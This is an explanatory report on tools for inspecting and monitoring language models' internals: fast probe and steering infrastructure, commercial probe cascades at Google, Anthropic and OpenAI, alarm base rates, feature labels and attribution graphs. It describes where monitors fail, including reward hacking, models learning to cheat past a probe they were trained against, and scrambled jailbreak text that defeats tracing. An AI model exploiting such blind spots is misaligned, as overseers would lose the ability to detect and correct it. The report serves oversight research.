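ORIGAMI handles mixed batches with a table that has one bit for every pairing of a request and a tool. It updates the table before each forward pass, and each tool's kernels read it to find which rows of the batch to process. The table stays at the same memory address, so the recording remains valid when the table's contents change. An operator can also switch a tool off for everyone between two passes, which takes microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM with Llama 3.1 8B took 28 seconds.

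For attention scores, ORIGAMI replaces FlashAttention with a modified version called FlashInspect, which keeps only the scores above a threshold $t$. For any one token, the attention scores in a head sum to one. If $k$ of them are at least $t$, they add up to at least $kt$, so

$$kt \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le \frac{1}{t}$$

With a threshold of 0.1, each token can have at most ten qualifying scores per head, however long the prompt is. For a 100,000-token prompt, FlashInspect would keep at most a million of the roughly five billion scores per head.

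FlashInspect has to choose which scores to keep before their final values are available. Attention computes $e^{s}$ for each earlier token, where $s$ is the product of query and key, and divides it by the sum over all of them. FlashAttention processes the tokens in blocks, so the full sum is available only at the end. But a token's share can only shrink as the running sum grows, so FlashInspect can safely drop any token whose share is already below the threshold.

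Suppose that the threshold is 0.3 and the first block has exponentials of 4 and 1. Their shares so far are 0.8 and 0.2, so FlashInspect keeps the 4 and drops the 1. The next block has 10 and 1, which brings the sum to 16. FlashInspect keeps the 10, whose share is 0.625. A final check finds that the share of the 4 has fallen to 0.25 and removes it. (The real algorithm also rescales the numbers to stop them growing too large.)

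This view can miss attention that is spread over many tokens. A head that attends evenly to 100 tokens gives each a score of 0.01, so with a threshold of 0.1 FlashInspect would return nothing for it, and the overseer could not tell which tokens the head was attending to.

### What it costs to look

Blum and colleagues measured how much their tools slowed vLLM. Across nine published methods and four models, throughput (tokens processed per second) fell by an average of 1.84%. The next table shows the added delay between output tokens.

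| Task | Method | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Steer one layer | ORIGAMI | 1.2% |
| Steer one layer | NNsight | 154% |
| Steer one layer | TransformerLens | 443% |
| Extract attention scores | FlashInspect | 4.9% |
| Extract attention scores | recomputing them | 22.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder on one layer | ORIGAMI | 2.6–9.1% |
| Sparse autoencoders on five layers | ORIGAMI | 13.5–42.8% |

NNsight, the package behind NDIF's remote experiments, took about two and a half times as long per token as plain vLLM. TransformerLens, another research library, took more than five times as long. Both are designed for flexible research rather than for serving customers. Blum and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the loss of CUDA graphs, since in their tests both packages launched every kernel from the CPU. EasySteer, a steering package that can use CUDA graphs, matched ORIGAMI's speed on simple steering,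 which supports their explanation.

Sparse autoencoders need far more computation and memory than probes. They add computation for every token, and running them on five layers reduced throughput by up to 29.9%. Their weights also take up memory that would otherwise hold the keys and values the model keeps for each open request. In a test on Llama 3.1 70B, five autoencoders occupied 11.5 GB on each graphics processor. The server could handle about 35 requests at once with them loaded and about 50 after ORIGAMI switched them off and reclaimed the memory. An operator might therefore run a probe all the time but an autoencoder only when something looks wrong.

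ORIGAMI doesn't separate one tool's memory from another's or check custom kernels for safety. So, like Garcon, it is better suited to colleagues who trust each other than to a public service.

### Models split over several processors

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) applies the logit lens to models split across four graphics processors. The logit lens takes the activations at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores give a rough idea of which token the model would choose if it stopped at that layer.

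Desai and colleagues' system copies each new token's activations during normal generation and converts them into vocabulary scores only after the answer is complete. For a 1,500-token answer from a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, saving one vector per layer for each token takes about 2 GB. Saving all the vocabulary scores would take about 16 times as much space with Llama's 128,000-entry vocabulary, so the system keeps only the top few after conversion.

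On Llama 3.1 8B, the system produced 25 tokens a second while recording, against 0.6 for an earlier tool rebuilt for the comparison. The earlier tool ran the model again for each layer, so most of the 41-fold gain probably comes from avoiding that repetition. Memory use fell by up to a factor of seven. The researchers also ran the system on Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are too large for any one of the four processors.

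*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes work with a larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters and ran on eight graphics processors at a time. Goodfire's engineers avoided incomplete vectors by copying activations only at the point in each layer where the processors had already combined their partial results. They also tagged every activation with its document and position so that they could undo the batching later.

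Goodfire collected the activations of one layer for 3 billion tokens, about 33 TB after compression. Each group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten groups needed about six hours. The engineers could do without CUDA graphs because the model was processing finished texts, many tokens at a time. CUDA graphs matter more when a model generates one token after another, so this method suits collecting training data for a sparse autoencoder better than monitoring live conversations.

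### Probes in commercial use

Google has put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment. They also tested a cascade that accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and otherwise lets Gemini 2.5 Flash decide. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars on most of these comparisons overlap.

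Anthropic's cascade screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from every layer and updates its score with each token of the answer, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Scoring each token complicates training because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% on the shared opening.

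Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in the text a different weight in the training loss:

$$v_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar z_k}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, averaged over 16 tokens. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so training does not penalise the probe for treating the opening as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets heavy weight, which suits a system where one alarm can end an answer.

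When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and combines the two scores. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested this on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier one, which checked every exchange with a language model. A newer classifier and faster software account for roughly a threefold reduction on their own. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026) that Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user.

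OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own AI agents as well as its customers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the company tunes the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes more false alarms.

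OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. This is a sensible precaution because probes test only for things chosen in advance. If the probes miss a new kind of misbehaviour entirely, the sample has about an even chance of including at least one case after 14 occurrences, and a 95% chance after 59. It could still miss a rare event that does serious harm the first time it happens.

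Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. "Know" is a strong word for this finding, because the signal shows that information about the cheating is present, but not that the model acts on it.

Booth writes that Goodfire has also used probe signals to reward models for solving problems in the right way. The company has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems. If a developer trains a model against a probe, the model might learn to cheat in ways the probe does not detect. An overseer would then need a different test to check whether the cheating had stopped.

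### How many alarms are real

A probe can have low error rates and still produce mostly false alarms, because the behaviour it looks for is rare. If a fraction $r$ of sessions is bad, and a monitor flags a fraction $d$ of the bad sessions and $f$ of the good ones, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{dr}{dr + f(1-r)}$$

If one session in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of good ones will be correct in only about 1% of its flags. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 94 of them along with 8,691 of the 99,900 good ones.

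| Caught | False alarms | Bad sessions flagged, of 100 | Good sessions flagged, of 99,900 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8.7% | 94 | 8,691 | 1.1% |
| 100% | 8.7% | 100 | 8,691 | 1.1% |
| 91.4% | 0.7% | 91 | 699 | 12% |
| 94% | 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 48% |

Catching every bad session would barely help, but reducing false alarms would help a lot. The third row uses the error rates of Google's selected probe on short prompts, and even at those rates, seven in eight flags would be wrong. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

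A second classifier can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the 94% monitor and made its mistakes independently, the two together would leave 88 bad sessions and 756 good ones flagged, so about 10% of those flags would be correct. In practice, two classifiers often make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the scores of two language-model classifiers agreed with each other more than their probe's scores agreed with those of a language-model classifier. Pairing a language model with a probe may therefore be more useful than pairing it with another language model. In the December trial, the probe escalated about 110 exchanges for every one that the full system flagged for refusal.

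Without further filtering, people have to review every flag. At five minutes each, the 8,785 flags from the 94% monitor would take one reviewer about 18 working weeks, and about 92 of them would be false alarms for every real case. The probe gives a score and perhaps a position in the text, but no reason for the alarm, so the reviewer has to read the conversation or look further into the model to find one.

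## Summarised views: feature pages, labels and graphs

A reviewer who wants to know why a probe raised an alarm cannot read the activations behind it, so reviewers use summarised views. These are pages, lists, graphs or texts that represent a much larger amount of internal data. A useful view is short enough to read, faithful to what the model computes, and sufficient to answer the reviewer's question. These requirements often conflict. The complete residual stream for the phrase "The truth is the" is faithful, but reading it would take five months. The label "Texas" on an activation is short but may be wrong. A list of the words the model favoured at layer 16 may be short and accurate, but it does not explain why the model refused a request.

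### What a summary leaves out

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits every summary. In words, processing data cannot add information about whatever the data might tell you. Let $Y$ be what the overseer wants to know, $X$ the activations, and $S$ a summary computed from $X$ alone. Then

$$I(Y;S) \le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal only if $S$ keeps everything in $X$ that bears on $Y$, which is the exact meaning of "sufficient". The same summary can be sufficient for one question and useless for another.

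Suppose that the activations settle 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false, and the summary has room for 100 bits. If the overseer names a question in advance, one bit answers it. Otherwise all the facts $X_1, \dots, X_{1000}$ compete for the same space:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} I(X_i;S) \le 100$$

The summary then holds at most a tenth of a bit per fact on average. If a page listed 100 of the answers, its reader would have to guess the other 900 and would get 55% of randomly chosen questions right.

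The inequality does not account for the effort needed to extract information. In an hour, a person may learn far more from a good feature page than from raw activations, even though the page contains less information.

Some early tools offered only summaries computed in advance. For activation atlases, published in 2019, researchers at OpenAI and Google ran a million images through an image classifier and arranged the resulting activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture of what each average represented. OpenAI's Microscope (2020) was a public library of similar pictures for the neurons of eight image models. Anyone could browse these views without running a model, but answering a question about a new image meant running the model elsewhere. The averaging in activation atlases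 also hides differences within each cell.

### Sparse autoencoders

Newer feature pages usually describe features from a sparse autoencoder, because single neurons are hard to label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, gives superposition as one likely reason. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

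A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$, computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature, and tries to rebuild $x$ from the active features:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i^\top x + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b_i$ determine when feature $i$ is active, $d_i$ is its direction, and $c$ is a fixed offset. In the standard version, training minimises

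$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over a great many activations. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Training keeps every $d_i$ at length one, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

Llama 3.1 8B has residual vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a dictionary 32 times that size has 131,072 features. If 50 of them are active on a token, identifying each one takes 17 bits and recording its strength takes 16, for a total of 1,650 bits, compared with 65,536 for the original vector.

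A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features but a larger error. The loss does not depend on the overseer's question, so training can ignore a rare concept if doing so adds little to the average error, even if the overseer cares about that concept most. Whatever the features fail to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, has no page or label. Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features and features that never activate among the known failures, and two dictionaries trained on the same model can disagree.

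### Examples, labels and scores

Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin, hosts feature pages for dozens of open models, from GPT-2 to recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B. It held 4 TB of data when Lin (2025) announced the code's release in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, and it now holds more than 5 TB. Each page shows the passages on which a feature was most active, the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses, and its density, which is how often it is active.

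A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading the examples that activate the feature most strongly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

To score a label, researchers can give it to a second language model, which predicts how active the feature will be on each token of new text. The score is the correlation $r$ between the predicted and real activity. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five scoring methods that need less compute, one of which tests what happens when researchers change the feature.

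A score of this kind depends heavily on the test text. Suppose that a feature responds only to "Texas" but has the label "US states":

| Test words | Real activity | Activity predicted from "US states" | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Ohio, Utah, river, seven | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.41 |
| Texas, river, seven, lamp, green | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

The label is equally wrong in both rows, but the second text contains nothing that would expose the mistake.

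Labels are often too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features could each reasonably be labelled "say 'during'". They also describe how specific features can take cases away from general ones, which may leave a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. If that feature were labelled "US cities", a reader who saw that it was inactive would wrongly conclude that the model was not processing New York.

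The top examples can mislead even a careful labeller. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. A neuron's top sentences from one text collection often seemed to share a clear theme, but its top sentences from another collection seemed to share a different one.

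Ameisen and colleagues had similar trouble with features. One feature helped Anthropic's 18-layer research model recall that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. For addition, they could check their labels against every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, based on the text that followed it in the examples. Checking the full set of sums showed that it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. Few subjects allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes about refusals or deception would be much harder to notice.

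Top examples also show little about a feature's effect on distant text. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured which earlier tokens caused neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to activate. The eight preceding tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at a token before the one where the model made the prediction. A page that shows only the words around an activation peak and the next words the feature promotes would miss such effects.

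Sources differ on how automatic labels compare with human ones. EleutherAI found the two similar, and Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes neuron labels from small open models as at or slightly above human quality. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. These findings may be compatible, because a label can predict a feature's activity on sample text quite well but still be too vague to explain the feature's role in a particular computation.

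A feature's top examples can mislead, and Neuronpedia partly addresses this by letting visitors test the feature on their own text. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* calls such testing crucial for this reason, and demonstrates it on a GPT-2 feature that seems to concern Star Wars, using a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. An overseer should also try sentences that ought not to activate the feature, such as one about a different film series.

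### Finding the right page

Even perfect labels would take a long time to read. People read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, so reading ten-word labels for all 131,072 features in one dictionary for one layer would take about 92 hours. Neuronpedia offers search over more than 50 million features and other vectors, and reading ten words about each would take about 17 working years.

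In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave the usual advice for large collections, which is to show an overview first, let people zoom and filter, and give details only on demand. On Neuronpedia, a visitor can search labels by meaning or submit a text and see which features the text activates most. A label search can't find a feature whose label is wrong. Searching with a text avoids that problem, but the visitor needs a text that makes the model produce the behaviour they want to study.

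Monitor, an interface from the research organisation Transluce, starts from a single conversation. It ranks neurons by how unusually active they are or by how much they influence a chosen word, and shows the top ones with their automatically generated labels. Steinhardt reports using it to study why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Transluce found that neurons for Bible verses, where 9:8 comes before 9:11, were active. Switching those neurons off led the model to the right answer.

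The choice of ranking affects what a reviewer notices. When neurons are ranked by how unusual their activity is, a neuron with ordinary activity may rank low despite having a large effect. Ranking by influence avoids this, but only for the word the reviewer chose, and the important decision may have happened elsewhere.

### How an attribution graph is built

A feature page covers one feature across many texts, while an attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but approximates the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of reconstructing one activation vector. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises reconstruction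 error and the number and strength of active features.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced the MLPs, the model chose the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

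Those errors are too large to ignore, so for each prompt the researchers add back the difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitation. They also fix the attention scores and normalisation at their values from the original run. The patched model then gives exactly the original output. Because the researchers forced this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

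With those values fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, the arrow between them gets the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its input, and a threshold on that input decides whether the feature is active. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely outputs and the reconstruction errors. Error nodes have arrows out but none in, so a path traced backwards stops if it reaches one.

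### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each arrow, ignoring its sign, and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to one. If $N$ is the table of rescaled arrows, $N^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $N^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

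$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose that the output "Austin" gets 40% of its input from a "Texas" feature and 60% from a "say Austin" feature, which in turn gets half its input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the output is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the arrows that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually removes around 90% of the nodes and all but one in 500 arrows, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The next table shows the effect on one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

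| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning removes paths that are weak on this prompt, including any large set of paths that matter only in combination.

The choice of transcoder also involves a trade-off between readability and detail. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven steps through "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The shorter graph would omit this reinforcement even if it occurs in the original model.

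A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D mattered for predicting the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one. The right grouping depends on the question, and someone studying how the model handles capital letters would need to keep these features apart.

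In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The grouped graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use both routes.

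Lindsey and colleagues say that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. The figure is a rough personal estimate, but it is more informative than good examples alone.

Some of the failures have known causes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". The graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" preceded it. The graph leaves out that step because the method holds the attention scores fixed. The researchers also gave the model a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious gap for an overseer, because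 people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model confidently made up a fact, an overseer may need to know why those features were inactive.

### What newer versions changed

The attention problem was one of the first that Anthropic's researchers addressed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention scores in terms of the features that interact to produce them, and adds this information to the graphs.

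Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* announced a public library for making graphs of open models. People can also use the library through Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues then brought together researchers from five organisations to replicate and extend the work.

Other groups have adapted the method to images. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Its pruned graphs still have a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers models that take both images and text, but relies on human experts to work out the final circuit from each graph.

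That last step remains slow. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say it takes one to two hours for a full graph. The post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes spending several days annotating activations by hand, then trying to run related prompts and group the nodes by how they responded. *ADAG* groups neurons that depend on the same input tokens and raise or lower the same outputs.

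Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini labels each feature from five examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the labels into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the middle step, such as "Texas", 97 times. In two of the other three cases, the graph contained the relevant features but the method missed them. In the third, the features were absent.

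They also compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model had to pick which of ten features belonged to a group, given the group's description. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. When the program sorted every feature in the graph, the score rose to 93%, but part of that gain may come from an easier test, because the nine wrong options are features the program left ungrouped. After it has sorted everything relevant, those features probably have little to do with the prompt.

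Such scores show only that a description fits its group, and the groups may still not explain the computation. On arithmetic, the same program produced labels too coarse to show the known steps. Across eight groups of neurons in the Dallas task, *ADAG*'s automatic labels predicted effects on the output better than human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. But its label for what activates the "say Austin" group scored lower than the human one, at 0.44 against 0.67.

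When grouping takes little effort, researchers can search for surprises without a particular question in mind. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten, of which two seemed worth reporting. In one, the small model Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Annotating all 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken at least 1,000 hours. Nobody read the other 990, so the experiment does not show how many interesting graphs the ratings missed.

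### Checking a view by intervention

Researchers who use these views respond that they can test a graph on the original model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues finalised their labels and groups before measuring the effects of changes. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for "say a capital", as expected from the graph. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model uses a "Texas" step, which a feature page or probe score could not have shown.

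Ameisen and colleagues tested graphs more broadly by switching off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, but individual arrows can be wrong.

The tests are weaker than they may appear, for reasons the same paper explains. If the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the test repeats much of the calculation that produced the arrow. The informative effects are those further along, especially in the model's output. The researchers also made choices that make a graph easier to confirm. They usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to push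 features to negative values, which the model never produces itself, before the output changed.

Predictions also get worse over more layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the patched one that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. In their addition example, Haiku answered 98 when they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, but the model answered 91.

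An intervention can show that a view is missing something. If suppressing every path in a graph leaves the answer unchanged, the model must have another route to it. The intervention can't show what that route is, though. And when an intervention has the expected effect, an overseer may stop looking for what the view omits.

Some designers would let users intervene in the model directly from the view. Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, argues that every display is an interpretation, and that people understand a system better by manipulating it than by being given explanations. She proposes letting readers follow a token through the layers, compare several ways of drawing its path, and write notes on it. Her prototype uses the smallest GPT-2. She had not yet tested it with users, so the benefit remains a hypothesis. *CLT-Forge* (2026) already lets researchers group features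 on screen and change a whole group to see the effect.

All these checks require access to the running model. Anyone can repeat the Dallas experiment on an open model through Neuronpedia, but only Anthropic can repeat it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can explore the published Haiku graphs in detail but must rely on Anthropic's interventions to know whether the graphs are right.

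## Why a model's internals do not form a fixed image

Anthropic can publish a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question because the model has already answered it. An outsider with a different question needs another run and another graph. A developer therefore can't prepare views of the whole model once and let anybody browse them like an online map, although that would be more convenient.

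Map providers cut the world into square images called tiles. Each zoom level usually has four times as many tiles as the one before, so level 19, which is detailed enough to show individual buildings, has 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion. A provider can draw the popular tiles in advance and the others when somebody first opens them, then send everyone the same files. This works because, although roads change, the ground is the same for everyone at any given time.

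There is a simple argument that nobody can serve a language model this way:

1. Nobody can prepare a picture of something that does not exist yet.
2. A model's activations do not exist until it processes a particular input.
3. There are too many possible inputs to run them all in advance.

It follows that nobody can prepare a complete picture of a model's activations.

The claim about the number of inputs depends on prompt length. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000¹⁰, or about 10⁵¹, ten-token prompts, but nearly all are gibberish. English has only about 700 billion plausible ten-token passages, assuming roughly one bit per character and 3.94 characters per token. That is less than three times the number of tiles at level 19, and ten groups of processors at the speed Goodfire reported for Kimi K2 could run them all in about 20 months. But each further token multiplies the number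 of passages by about 15. At 100 tokens there are more than 10¹¹⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Llama 3.1 405B accepts prompts a thousand times longer.

The argument rules out a complete picture, but an overseer may not need one. A prepared view might be good enough if it relied on the model's fixed weights, a well-chosen sample of prompts, or a stable set of features.

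### The weights are fixed

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are the same for every prompt, so a provider can store them, along with any view that depends only on them, such as the list of tokens that a feature promotes.

But the effect of the weights depends on the input. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with weights of 1 and −1, produces 2 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for (1, 3). The weights are the same in both cases, so a picture of them could not show whether the neuron contributed to an answer. Attribution graphs also depend on the input, because the value of each arrow includes the activation of the feature it starts from.

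An overseer with the weights could work out the activations for any prompt by running the forward pass. Storing the weights therefore lets the overseer produce views on request, but the activations still have to be computed.

### A sample of inputs

Samples are good for finding out what a model usually does. They are much weaker evidence about rare events. Suppose that a developer runs $n$ randomly chosen prompts and some internal pattern never appears. If the pattern occurs on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of missing it every time is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

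$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a developer runs a million prompts without seeing the pattern, they can be 95% confident that it occurs on no more than about three prompts in a million. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still produce it about 3,000 times daily.

Even this limit holds only if future prompts resemble the sample. Findings from one set of texts may not hold for another. The BERT neurons that seemed to have one theme in one text collection seemed to have a different theme elsewhere, and Google's probe caught most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. People who want to get around safeguards also have a reason to write prompts unlike any in the sample. A developer can use a sample to describe common behaviour, but should not treat it as a survey of everything the model can do.

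### A legend of features

A feature dictionary might work like a map's legend, which a reader can use on any part of the map. A researcher would train a sparse autoencoder and label its features once, then use the labels to read the activations from any new prompt. Someone would still have to run the model on each prompt, but most of the slow work of interpretation would already be finished.

This is the best of the replies, and Neuronpedia's feature pages already work roughly like this. Its success depends on three conditions that researchers can measure. The features have to keep their meanings across contexts. Different training runs should produce much the same features, or a reader will not know what a dictionary has left out. The labels also have to stay correct when the developer updates the model.

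### How representations change with context

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a prompt can reorganise how a model represents familiar words. They used Llama 3.1 8B through NDIF. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid and recorded the words along a random walk across it. The model received only this list, so it had to infer which words were neighbours to continue the list correctly.

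The researchers averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages on the two axes along which they varied most. As the list grew, the plotted words came to form a grid like the hidden one. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as on the ring.

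Flat plots of high-dimensional data can mislead, so the team also measured how close neighbouring words were, using a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if they are not. Suppose that the hidden order is apple–car–bird and that the words have positions 0, 5 and 1 on a line. Counting each link once, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If the positions change to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 2. In the experiment, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggests that the new arrangement helped it to predict the next word. A model that merely copied pairs it had already seen would have produced a different accuracy curve.

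New meanings did not always replace the old ones. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two strongest axes still showed the normal weekly cycle, and the scrambled ring appeared on the third and fourth. A stored label such as "days of the week" could therefore be correct but omit the relation the model needed for the task. A dictionary prepared in advance would have no label for that relation, because the researchers invented it in the prompt.

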